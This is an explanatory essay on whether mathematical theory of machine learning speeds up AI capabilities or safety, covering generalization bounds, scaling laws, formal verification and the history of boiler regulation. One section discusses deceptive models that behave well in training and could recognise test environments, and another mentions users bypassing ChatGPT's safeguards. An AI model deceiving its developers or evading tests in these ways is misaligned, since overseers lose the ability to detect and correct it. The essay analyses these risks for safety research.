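# Do better mathematical foundations for machine learning speed up capabilities or safety, and how could one test it?

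## What counts as foundations, as progress and as acceleration

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its dominant method, deep learning, uses neural networks, and no one can fully explain why it works so well. No accepted theory uses a description of a network and its data to predict what the trained system will do. Mathematical foundations would fill this gap. They are definitions, theorems and quantitative laws from which researchers can derive or predict how learning systems behave.

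People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing harm, disagree about how much they would gain from better mathematical foundations for machine learning. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but some arises because "theory" covers several quite different kinds of result and "speeds up safety" combines several claims.

### How training works

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. The largest networks have trillions of them. The function consists of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds more weights, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to every resulting number, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A network's architecture is the way its layers fit together. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a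 word or piece of a word) that might come next.

Engineers then choose the data and the loss. For a language model, the data are text, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next, so it grows as the predictions get worse. The loss is 0.69 if the network gave that token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. The weights start out random. The computer calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, the step is w ← w − η∇L(w), where w is the weights, ∇L(w) is the slope of the loss (the gradient), and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Training repeats this step, called gradient descent, a very large number of times.

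Everything in that loop is open to inspection. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) compare it to a physical system whose equations of motion are known and in which an experimenter can record every quantity. They say it is difficult to understand because billions of numbers interact nonlinearly and the data are hard to describe simply.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) shows how much we can know about the training process. Training runs do not normally repeat exactly, because computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The team fixed the order of every sum, the random numbers and the sequence of the data. Anyone can now replay any step in the training of their 1.6-billion-weight language model on one ordinary machine and get the same result to the last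 bit. An auditor who had checked every step would know exactly how training produced the weights, but would still have to run the model to find out what it does.

The unpredictability begins during training. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), a technical report on a family of large language models, describes instabilities that appear with trillions of weights and tens of trillions of tokens but not in smaller experiments. To look for instabilities, the developers tried to provoke them, for example by training a 28-layer model at three times its best learning rate.

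*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) explains that two trained networks with equally low loss on the training data can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers discover which behaviour they have got only after training. The standard example is a video-game agent trained to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right-hand end.

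### Worst-case guarantees, predictive laws and proofs about programs

Statistical learning theory provides worst-case guarantees. Suppose a program has a fixed list of rules for telling spam from other mail and picks one of them after seeing N examples. Its error rate on those examples is visible, and its error rate on future mail is not. A theorem in Zhao (2026), *From Approximation to Emergence*, limits the gap between the two. Write |H| for the number of rules on the list. If

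N ≥ (ln(2|H|) + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²),

then with probability at least 1 − δ the two error rates differ by at most ε, for every rule on the list at once. The proof takes two steps. For one rule fixed in advance, the chance that the sample misleads by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2Nε²), a standard result known as Hoeffding's inequality. Adding up that chance over all the rules gives 2|H|e^(−2Nε²), and the formula gives the N at which the total drops to δ. With a million rules, a gap of five percentage points and 99% confidence, 3,823 examples are enough. A billion rules need 5,205.

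The theorem assumes that the examples are drawn independently from the same source as the future cases. It assumes nothing else about the data or about how the program made its choice, so its guarantee must hold even for the least favorable data and the worst choice. For large networks, classical guarantees of this type are usually too loose to be informative.

Learning mechanics gives up certainty to gain accuracy. Simon and colleagues, who named it, propose a physics-like theory of training that is tested by experiment and predicts average behaviour, much as the gas law relates pressure to volume without tracking individual molecules. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) propose a law of this type in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. Engineers already knew that a language model's loss falls as a power of the amount of training text, but they did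 not know what sets the exponent.

The derivation uses two measurements of the text. The first is the uncertainty about the next token that further context could still remove, which shrinks as n^(−γ) with the number n of tokens already seen. The second is the strength of the statistical link between two tokens, which falls as n^(−β) with the distance n between them. In a sample of P tokens, chance alone produces links of strength about 1/√P, so a network can learn only from stronger links, which reach back about P^(1/(2β)) tokens. Substituting this distance for n in the first relation gives a loss that approaches its floor as P^(−γ/(2β)).

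For TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, the team measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which makes the exponent 0.185. Ten times as much text should therefore remove about 35% of the loss that more text can remove. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the exponent is 0.141 and the reduction about 28%. The losses of small models that the team trained from scratch matched both exponents, within the margin of error, over most of the range. However, γ is calculated from the losses of trained networks, so using the formula requires training a network first. The tests also cover links spanning a few tens of tokens, whereas the leading models process a hundred thousand tokens or more. Further experiments could refute this law, but not Zhao's theorem.

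Formal semantics gives a program an exact mathematical meaning, so that people can prove things about it. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) does this for neural networks in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. One of its theorems covers backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the gradient of the loss by working backwards through the network's operations. Backpropagation is proved to yield the true derivative for any well-formed network in the system, provided that each elementary operation has a correct derivative rule. The result holds for exact real numbers, and functions with a kink need extra conditions. The proof does not cover code that runs on graphics chips, which is explicitly assumed to agree with the mathematics. The theorem guarantees that each training step uses the correct gradient, but it does not predict the result of training.

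The same machinery supports formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification, a precise written statement of what it must or must not do. George and colleagues applied their checker to a simple classifier of handwritten digits that was right on 349 of 360 test images. For 318 of them, the checker certified that no shift of up to 0.02 in any of the input numbers would change the answer.

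The coin-collecting agent illustrates the difference between a worst-case guarantee, formal verification and a predictive law. A worst-case guarantee could show that the agent will do well on more levels with the coin at the right-hand end, but it would no longer apply if someone moved the coin, because the new levels would come from a different source. Formal verification could in principle show that a particular trained agent reaches the coin wherever it is, once someone had written down that requirement and found a proof. A predictive law would predict which behaviour training is likely to produce. Levine considers a one-dimensional version of the game in which the coin's position is random in a small fraction of training episodes, and asks how likely the trained network is to chase the coin and how likely it is to head right regardless. A theorem answers this question for the simplest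 linear agents, and the answer depends on how the input encodes the scene. The problem is open for networks of finite width, even those with two neurons.

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, does not fit neatly under any of these headings. It is a Bayesian theory that links how a model generalizes to the geometry of its loss function. Its theorems are exact, but they describe the average behaviour of a learner that weighs all parameter settings by how well they fit the data. After n examples, such a learner's expected error is about λ/n, where λ is smaller when there is more room around the best settings. If a model has d parameters and its loss is bowl-shaped around a single best setting, λ = d/2. In a toy model with two parameters a and b and loss a²b², every point on either axis is a best setting, and λ is 1/2 instead of 1, which halves the expected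 error. Gradient descent is not a Bayesian learner, and according to Levine, whether it also favours solutions with more room around them is a central open question.

### Progress, lag and differential effect

Capabilities progress is an improvement in what AI systems can do, or a reduction in the resources needed to get them to do it. A convenient measure of that reduction is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an innovation cuts the computation needed to reach a given performance. If a new method takes one month to reach a loss that used to take three months on the same machines, its gain is three.

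Safety progress is improvement in how well people can predict, verify and correct what AI systems do. An example would be mechanistic estimation, which estimates how often a network behaves in some way from its internal structure, without sampling its outputs. Levine wants safe AI to be legible, steerable and cooperative. The first two aims fit this definition, because legible internals help with prediction and verification, and steering is a form of correction. Cooperation falls mostly outside it, because Levine uses the word for a property of a whole society of people and AIs.

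These definitions classify results by their effects, whatever the researchers intended, and one result can count as both capabilities and safety progress. With a law for the loss, a company can predict how much another trillion tokens of text would lower it, which is capabilities progress. The law is safety progress only to the extent that it also helps people predict how the system will behave. A low loss alone is little help with that, because a system can do well in training and still behave differently in new situations, as the coin collector did.

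To accelerate something is to make it happen earlier than it otherwise would. The differential effect of an input, such as money or talent for theory, is how much more it speeds up safety than capabilities. In an invented example, a research programme brings a reliable test for deception forward by three years and a certain level of capability forward by two, so the differential effect is one year in favour of safety. More capable systems still arrive two years earlier, which anyone who thinks legislatures need those two years will count as a harm. Real cases are harder to assess than this example, which measures both effects in years, because safety has no agreed unit like the compute-equivalent gain.

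Lag is the number of years between the first clear statement of a theoretical idea and its routine use in practice. It applies to theory-first techniques, whose theory came out before the technique was in use. Practice-first techniques were in use before their theory came out. Simon and colleagues point out that steam engines came before thermodynamics, and that trial and error produced aeroplanes before there was much aerodynamic theory, though the theory then led to better aeroplanes. Dating the start and end of a lag takes judgement, because an early paper may contain an idea without stating it clearly, and a successful demonstration is not yet routine use.

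### Four questions and three positions

"Does theory speed up safety?" combines four questions, which the law of Cagnetta and colleagues illustrates. The first is whether theory helps at all. Here it plausibly does, because it explains an exponent that nobody could account for and hints at where to look for architectures that learn more from the same text. The second is whether the help comes soon enough, which depends on the lag and on how much time there is. An idea that takes twenty years to reach practice is of little use to someone who expects the decisive systems in five. The third is whether capabilities or safety gets more of the help. A better forecast of how much extra data will improve a model mainly helps capabilities. The fourth is whether the help would have come without the theory. Here at least some of it did, since companies were planning training runs with scaling laws well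 before anyone derived an exponent from the statistics of text. They could train some small models and draw a line through the results.

Each question needs its own evidence. One well-documented case can show that theory sometimes helps. Questions about timing require dates for many ideas, including those that never reached practice, and comparing effects on safety and capabilities requires measuring both. Learning what would have happened without the theory requires a comparison with otherwise similar people who lacked it, which is rarely possible with historical cases.

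Advocates of foundations argue that a mathematical theory of learning would bring trustworthy AI sooner than engineering alone. Some sceptics think theory generally comes after the engineering it explains, too late to shape the systems people are worried about. Others think a theory good enough to help safety would speed up capabilities at least as much.

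## The case that foundations shorten the path to trustworthy systems

Advocates of foundations argue that safety depends on theory more than capabilities do. Developers can improve capabilities by trial and error. They test many architectures and training methods and keep whatever raises the scores, and a failed attempt wastes only time and money. Some safety failures, however, would be irreversible, so a system has to behave well the first time it could cause one, in conditions that nobody has been able to rehearse. Because trial and error gives no confidence about untried conditions, that confidence has to come from understanding why the system behaves as it does.

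Hoogland (2025), in the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, compares AI developers with the builders of early steam engines, who were "pushing ahead without a deep understanding of how this works" until boilers exploded. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of civil engineering then brought failures below 0.4% per decade. But theory was not the only thing that changed. Builders also moved from iron to steel, and they had many collapses to learn from.

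Both premises of the one-chance argument can be disputed. Capabilities work also has one-chance problems, because the largest training runs cost too much to repeat often, and the developers of the Qwen models met instabilities at full scale that had not appeared in smaller experiments. Much safety work, on the other hand, allows second chances. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, and that users got around its safeguards within a day. That is evidence against relying on tests, but a company can also patch a chatbot and learn from the failure. The one-chance argument applies to failures after which nobody could patch the system, such as a system more capable than people taking control from them. Its strength depends on whether milder failures of the same kind would come first and whether developers would learn enough from them.

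### How much testing can establish

Developers might try to make up for having no second chance by running a very large number of tests beforehand. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A tester who has seen no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Bounding the rate at 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, and bounding it at one in a billion takes about three billion.

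It is easy to infer too much from a record without failures. Dalrymple and colleagues infer that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in probably has a failure rate below one per million miles. But the 95% upper confidence bound is three per million miles, and a car that averages one failure per million miles still has a 37% chance of covering that distance without a failure.

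Butler and Finelli (1993) described this problem for aviation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a flight system whose probability of failing on a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. A system that just met this requirement would run for about ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years, between failures. With ten thousand copies running in parallel, testers would still wait about 114 years for a single failure.

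The two NASA researchers also examined the obvious shortcuts, such as fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the falling failure rate. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed the first six bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the program would have to run for about 340,000 years to reveal the last one.

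Another shortcut is to have three teams write the same program separately and use the majority output. If each version errs once in a million inputs, and the errors are independent, two versions will err on the same input only about three times in a trillion. The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and found that versions failed together far more often than they would if their errors were independent. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a similar calculation for groups of AI models that screen malicious inputs. It requires the models to fail independently, which seems unlikely if they were trained on much the same text.

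Language models are easier to test in one respect, because a test can take a second instead of ten hours. A thousand machines could therefore run three billion tests in five weeks. Butler and Finelli allow for such cases. By their formula, a system that receives one input a month needs only 16 days of testing if each input takes a tenth of a second to check. A failure rate of one in a billion is not an absurd target for a chatbot, because a service that answers a billion questions a day would still fail about once a day.

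For language models, running three billion tests is therefore less of an obstacle than judging the answers. The formula also holds only if the tests come from the same source as the cases the system will meet in use. People who want to misuse a system violate this requirement by choosing inputs to make it fail. Conditions also change in response to the technology. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, which would make the earlier mileage a poor guide.

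Tests cannot establish very low failure rates for systems that face adversaries or new conditions, but that does not mean theory can. Butler and Finelli conclude that no experiment could show whether formal verification or having several versions of a program vote on the output produces more reliable software at the level aircraft need, and that the choice has to rest on extrapolation or "nonexperimental reasoning". A proof avoids this limit of testing only to the extent that people have good reason to believe its assumptions.

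### Systems that look alike in training

Hoogland's argument starts from the possibility that two different systems behave identically on every test, in which case more tests would not help. The most worrying example is a deceptive model, which acts as if it shares its developers' aims until it has an opportunity to do otherwise. Developers cannot use its behaviour in training to distinguish it from a model that does share their aims. The difference must lie in the network's internal structure, and to recognize it they need a theory that connects structure with behaviour.

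A different test, not just theory, can distinguish the two systems even though their training behaviour does not. Moving the coin exposed the video-game agent that had learned to run to the right. Such a test works if the tester guesses which change matters and the system does not recognize the test. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a deceptive system could look for features that only test environments have.

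Looking inside the network might get around this, but it need not involve much theory. Researchers could find by experiment that some internal pattern accompanies lying, and use it as a detector. They would still need a reason to trust the detector on systems unlike those they calibrated it on. A theory would be most valuable here, but no existing theory provides that reason. Singular learning theory, Hoogland's candidate, so far deals with data like the training data and small departures from them, whereas a deceptive model might misbehave only in situations that are very different.

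### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to replace test records with proofs wherever the stakes are high. Their approach, which they call guaranteed safe AI and which the UK's Safeguarded AI programme took up, combines three components:

1. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. For any output, it gives the possible consequences, with probabilities where people know them and a range of possibilities where they do not.
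2. A safety specification defines which consequences are acceptable. It might require that the probability of a collision stay below a set limit.
3. A verifier looks for a proof that the system, or one particular output, meets the specification in every case the world model allows. If it cannot find one, it may still be able to prove an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

The simplest example is an AI system that translates programs from C into Rust. The world model lists the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. The specification requires the new program to behave the same as the original and to be free of certain security flaws. For a self-driving car, the world model has to cover roads, weather and other drivers. The car would also monitor whether the model's assumptions still hold and switch to a simpler backup system if they fail. For a system that diagnoses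 diseases, the world model is a model of the human body.

One proposed scale for verifiers runs from 0, which offers no quantitative guarantee, to 10, a proof short enough for a person to read and check. Ad hoc testing scores 1. Strong guarantees begin at 8, where the verifier can calculate how much of the range of possible cases it has not covered.

Guaranteed safe AI relies heavily on formal verification and hardly at all on a theory of learning. The verifier can check outputs without knowing how the system was trained, even if nobody can interpret its weights. Dalrymple and colleagues do give learning theory a secondary use, since a rigorous account of how networks generalize could justify extrapolating from tests in a limited setting to a wider one. The success of their approach would still be weak evidence on whether learning mechanics or singular learning theory is worth funding for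 safety.

Critics think the proposal leaves the hardest work undone. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the safety problem has only "moved around a bit", because someone now has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort on listing specific dangers and examining each one, and also dismisses direct proofs about a network's weights, because even a few billion weights far exceed what verification tools can handle. Johnson and Butler had made a related point in *Design for Validation*. They argued that formal verification of aircraft and other life-critical systems is tractable only if engineers design the system for it, whereas a neural network's weights come from training.

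Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, illustrates the gap between a program and the world with the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs, but this did not prove that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes a fifth of the risk to software, so perfect software would still leave four-fifths of it. Biology is even harder to model. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

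Writing the specification is also difficult, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. They ask how one would formalize the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable proxy for harm might work in ordinary use but stop matching real harm once a capable system optimizes against it.

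Their first reply is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. This is correct, but it brings back the problem of how much testing is needed to establish a very low error rate. To keep the total risk of a thousand-step plan at one in a billion, ε has to be about one in a trillion. Unless well-tested physics guarantees that accuracy, establishing it would take about three trillion comparisons between the model and the world without an error.

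Another reply is that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. That may be so, but to carry out one plan, the system needs to predict only the events that matter to that plan, whereas a safety proof has to cover every way things could go wrong. The system's model might also be impossible for people to check.

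The most convincing reply is to prove narrower claims. Dalrymple and colleagues list tasks that need only a modest specification, such as a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials, a DNA synthesizer that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that stop working after a set time. Dickson's point about simulating a human body counts against a proof that a DNA sequence is harmless, but proving that a machine refuses a fixed list of sequences requires no such simulation. However, the list will not include a pathogen nobody has thought of. Narrow proofs would make an AI system's surroundings harder to attack or misuse, but they would not establish that the system itself is trustworthy.

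### Whether regulation has to wait for theory

Simon and colleagues also argue that a theory of learning would help with regulation, because "it is difficult to regulate a technology that we cannot clearly describe". A rule has to refer to something an inspector can check. Nobody knows which measurable properties of a large network determine whether it is safe, and researchers could use a theory to identify them. The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper, goes further in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, arguing that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them.

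The comparison with drugs supports requiring quantitative evidence more than requiring theory, because regulators approve drugs on clinical trial results, often without fully understanding how the drugs work. Steam boilers, which Hoogland's talk relies on, are a better test of whether oversight needs theory.

According to Hoogland, engineers improved steam engines by tinkering until 1817, when a passenger boat blew up at Norwich and killed ten people. A parliamentary committee then recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests, and asked for long-term research into the laws of gases. Thermodynamics and related theories followed within two to five decades, and explained both how engines work and when machines suddenly break. Before Hoogland's talk, Leveson's *High-pressure steam engines and computer software* (1994) had already compared steam engines with programs that control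 dangerous equipment.

The outline of the Norwich story is accurate. According to *The "Norwich Explosion" of 1817* (2011), a chapter in a history of early steamships, the boiler burst on Good Friday, just as the boat left Foundry Bridge with 22 people aboard. The inquest counted nine dead. By July, the committee's chair, Charles Harvey, was telling the House of Commons that eleven had died, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates.

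Calls for theory are harder to find. *An historical and descriptive account of the steam engine* (Partington, 1822) summarizes the evidence that engineers gave to the committee. Bryan Donkin, Timothy Bramah and John Taylor talked about iron, valves, gauges and tests, and none of them asked for research into gases. Harvey's bill would have required every steamboat to be registered, and an engineer to certify that its boiler was made of wrought iron and had proper safety valves. An inspector could check all of this decades before anyone had a theory of heat.

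No one needed such a theory to explain the accident, either. Donkin found that someone had cut out one end of the wrought-iron boiler and replaced it with cast iron. The committee also blamed a person who had insisted on overloading the safety valve. Neglect of this kind was familiar. The historian Richard Hills, quoted in *Why programs fail and get hacked* (2005), describes an explosion at Greenwich in 1803. The boy who knew how to run the engine had gone to catch eels, and a labourer stopped it without releasing the safety valve.

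Bramah's remedy was a second safety valve, locked so that the crew could not interfere with it. Partington records that a valve cost about £4, but the House still put off Harvey's bill for three months, a customary way of dropping one. In 1851, 34 years after Bramah suggested the locked valve, Parliament heard that the safety valves of a steamer called the *Cricket* had stayed tied down for seven days. Hansard reports that one member proposed essentially the same remedy as Bramah's, a valve on every steamboat boiler that the engineer could not control.

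By then physicists had stated the two main laws of thermodynamics, but boilers kept exploding. In the United States, 170 exploded in 1880 and killed 259 people, according to an inspection and insurance company's figures in *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* (Scientific American, March 1881). The number of boilers had grown enormously, so the risk from each one may have fallen. Still, thirty years of thermodynamics had not solved the problem, and there is little reason to expect that it would have, because thermodynamics determines how much work an engine can get out of heat, not when an iron plate will give way.

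If anything, the theory of heat that Hoogland celebrates contributed more directly to the capabilities of steam engines than to their safety. It explained why hotter steam at higher pressure, which made engines more dangerous, gets more work out of the same coal. Engineers already knew the benefit from experience. Taylor told the committee that an average Cornish engine raised about 20 million pounds of water by one foot per bushel of coal, and that the best high-pressure engines raised 43 to 45 million.

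Catastrophic explosions of pressure vessels are now extremely rare. Safety in Engineering's *Learning from Ignorance* (2022) describes the progress since the later nineteenth century as "largely empirical" for many decades, with designers and operators learning from accidents. It also attributes the high rate of early explosions to people manufacturing vessels before they understood them well enough, so science had a part in the improvement. In the United States, exploding steamboat engines had killed more than two thousand people by 1838, and the federal government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate. The science of metals and of how boilers behave under stress spread alongside inspection, insurance and better materials, so its separate contribution is hard to measure.

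The history of boiler regulation suggests that useful rules can come long before a mathematical theory, provided that people know which part fails. Harvey could point to a cast-iron plate and an overloaded valve, but nobody has yet found the corresponding part of a neural network. Finding it may take theory, careful experiment or both.

One piece of the 1817 evidence does support Hoogland's conclusion. Taylor had built a boiler with a cast-iron part and tested it with water at 100 pounds per square inch, well above its usual working pressure of about 40. It later broke under less than 20 pounds of steam because the heat had made the iron expand unevenly. The water test applied pressure without heat, so repeating it would not have revealed the weakness. An engineer who knew why cast iron cracks had a reason to distrust the result. That knowledge was qualitative, not a mathematical theory,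 but it was enough to justify choosing wrought iron.

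## The case that foundations follow practice

Steam engines came before thermodynamics, and sceptics of foundations think practice usually comes before theory. Theorists choose problems they can solve, so few of them study a complicated technology until it works and matters. By the time theorists understand it, engineers have moved on to something else. If AI follows this pattern, nobody will have a theory of the first dangerous systems until after those systems exist. Waiting for theory might even backfire, because researchers who use only methods with guarantees could end up with worse methods and fall behind those who don't require guarantees.

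### The alchemy exchange

The best-known exchange on the subject took place in December 2017, after Ali Rahimi of Google and the computer scientist Benjamin Recht won an award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for a paper of lasting influence. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi said that machine learning had "become alchemy", as Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reported. Alchemists made real discoveries in metallurgy and glass-making while believing that they could turn base metals into gold. Machine learning also worked without anyone knowing quite why, and people were starting to rely on it in health care and public debate. Rahimi wanted such systems to rest on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge".

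Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called the comparison insulting and wrong, because "engineering artifacts have almost always preceded the theoretical understanding". He said the telescope came before optics, radio before information theory and the computer before computer science. He explained that theorists are drawn to simple phenomena and take up a complex one only once it has practical importance.

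LeCun also argued that insisting on theory had already done damage. The loss of a neural network can have many local minima, so nobody could prove that gradient descent would reach a good one. For more than ten years, by LeCun's account, researchers neglected networks that worked well in favour of methods with proofs. One of the methods he mocked was random features, the subject of Rahimi and Recht's winning paper.

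LeCun's list is selective. Radio did come before information theory, but James Clerk Maxwell's equations had predicted radio waves about twenty years before anyone produced them. Alan Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936, before there were electronic computers. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (Windows on Theory, 2018), another theorist's comment on the exchange, compares alchemy with cryptography before Claude Shannon, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman put it on a mathematical footing. Diffie and Hellman published the idea of public-key encryption in 1976, before any such system was in public use. These cases show that theory can come first, but adding more examples to either list wouldn't show how often it does. The neglect of neural networks is better evidence for LeCun, although computers at the time were also too slow, and datasets too small, for anyone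 to see what large networks could do.

In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi asked for simple experiments and simple theorems that would let newcomers learn what experts know by intuition, and wrote that "math for math's sake won't help." A follow-up post to the speech, *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), puts better experiments ahead of more theory. It also corrects one of the speech's examples of mysterious behaviour, a model that stopped training after a change in how the software rounded numbers. A colleague found by ordinary debugging that the new rule had rounded a setting of 0.999 up to 1, which made the program divide by zero.

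LeCun, who was organizing a workshop on deep learning for mathematicians, also doubted that there would ever be simple theorems specific to neural networks. Synced quotes LeCun as saying that there might be none for the same reason that there are no general formulas for the flow of a fluid or the motion of three bodies under gravity. But engineers make extensive use of fluid theory without such formulas. Simon and colleagues mention the Reynolds number, which combines the width of a pipe with the speed, density and viscosity of the fluid. It indicates whether the flow will be turbulent, even though calculating a turbulent flow in detail is extremely hard. Learning mechanics aims for results of this kind.

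### Why the classical bounds failed

Sceptics can also point to a theory that failed. In 2017 the standard mathematical account of why learning works was the worst-case guarantee, which requires more examples as ln|H| grows, where |H| is the number of available rules. In the textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) show how to count the rules for a model with d adjustable numbers, or weights. If a computer stores each weight in 64 bits, there are at most 2^(64d) possible settings, so ln|H| is at most about 44d.

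For a network with a billion weights and a million training examples, the largest gap that the guarantee allows is

ε = √((ln(2|H|) + ln(1/δ)) / (2N)) ≈ √(4.4 × 10¹⁰ / (2 × 10⁶)) ≈ 149.

Two error rates can't differ by more than 1, because each lies between 0 and 1, so theorists call a bound of 1 or more on the gap vacuous. Guaranteeing a gap of at most five percentage points would take almost nine trillion examples. With a million examples and 99% confidence, the same formula gives that guarantee only for models with at most 112 weights.

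Counting every setting is crude. If training reached only a small, simple subset of them, the effective list of rules would be short, and a better calculation within the classical theory would give a useful bound. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) all but ruled out this possibility in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of thing, such as frogs and aeroplanes, and replaced the training labels with random ones. Then they trained standard networks on it without changing anything else about the training. The random labels had no pattern to learn, so a network confined to simple rules would have failed to fit them.

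The networks memorized the random labels. One with 1.6 million weights matched the random label of every training image but scored 9.78% on new images, about what guessing would achieve. When trained on the true labels, the same network also got every training image right and scored 85.75% on new ones. A different network learned 95.2% of the random labels on about a million images from a thousand categories. Networks could also fit images made of random noise, and training on random labels took only a small multiple of the usual time.

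If a bound on the gap between training and test accuracy depends only on the architecture, the training algorithm and the number of examples, it has the same value for both runs, because these were the same in both. With random labels, the gap was 90 percentage points, so any such bound, however it is proved, must also allow a gap of about 90 points with true labels, where the real gap was 14. To explain the success of deep learning, theorists would have to use something that differed between the runs, such as the labels or the particular weights that training found.

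Engineers had also explained their networks' success by the fact that they deliberately kept them simple, for example by penalizing large weights. When Zhang and colleagues removed that penalty and stopped training on randomly cropped copies of the images, accuracy on new images fell from 89% to 86%, so these techniques helped a little but were not the reason the network worked.

### What has been learned since

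None of this refuted the classical theorems, which guarantee good predictions when the list of rules is simple and leave open what happens when it is not. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why it is hard for such guarantees to cover networks that fit their training data perfectly. Suppose that 10% of labels are unpredictably wrong. A network that fits all its training labels has a training error of zero and a true error of at least 10%, so the gap between the two stays at 10 points or more however much data the network gets.

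In 2019 the theorist Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described how this regime relates to the classical one. As a model gets bigger, its error on new data first falls and then rises, as the textbooks predict, until the model is barely large enough to fit all its training data. Beyond that size the error falls again, sometimes below its previous minimum. Engineers were already building networks far larger than this because they worked better.

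The popular explanation for why neural networks predict well on new data is that many settings of the weights fit the training data, and gradient descent tends to find simple ones. For linear models, there is a proof that gradient descent can settle on the solution with the smallest weights. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that "simple" means something different in the classical theorem, which is about a short list of rules and would apply equally if each rule were complicated. They know of no theorem that a simple individual rule predicts better. It is also unclear which rules are simple, since a rule with a short description in one code can have a long one in another.

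Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, thinks that theorists had the answer decades ago. Before looking at the data, choose a code that can store any possible rule as a computer file, with shorter files for some rules than for others. If the trained network fits into a file of C bits, then, with probability at least 1 − δ, its true error exceeds its training error by at most about

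√((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2N)),

leaving out a small correction. The number of weights no longer appears, so a huge network that compresses well can have a better guarantee than a small one that does not. The formula also handles random labels correctly. Storing 50,000 random labels with ten possible values takes about 166,000 bits, which makes the bound 1.07. The guarantee is vacuous, as it should be for a network that has only memorized.

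Wilson's theorem applies to an individual network, but it works because there are few short files, at most 2^C with C bits. It does not explain why gradient descent, applied to photographs or text, finds weights that compress well. Something in the data, the architecture and the training process must account for that, and Simon and colleagues regard it as the main question this approach leaves open. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, a follow-up from 2020, offers an experimental hint. It reports that training on random labels can help a network when it later trains on real ones, so the network must have learned something useful about the images themselves.

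Compression eventually produced guarantees for language models. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first ones, for models with up to nearly a billion weights, but the models had to be compressed so severely that they generated poor text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) counted tokens instead of whole documents as examples. This provided far more data, and the guarantees reached a 70-billion-weight model that people actually used.

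A rough calculation shows why this became possible. A common recipe is to train a language model on 20 tokens per weight. If tokens were independent examples, the formula would still give a vacuous bound of 1.05 with 64 bits per weight, but 0.26 with 4 bits. The published bounds are on the loss, not the error rate, and account for each token's dependence on the ones before it. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) found in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* that rounding weights to a few bits degrades larger models less, so the guarantee gets stronger as models grow. A better compression method in *Requential Coding* (2026) gives tighter bounds, which also improve with scale.

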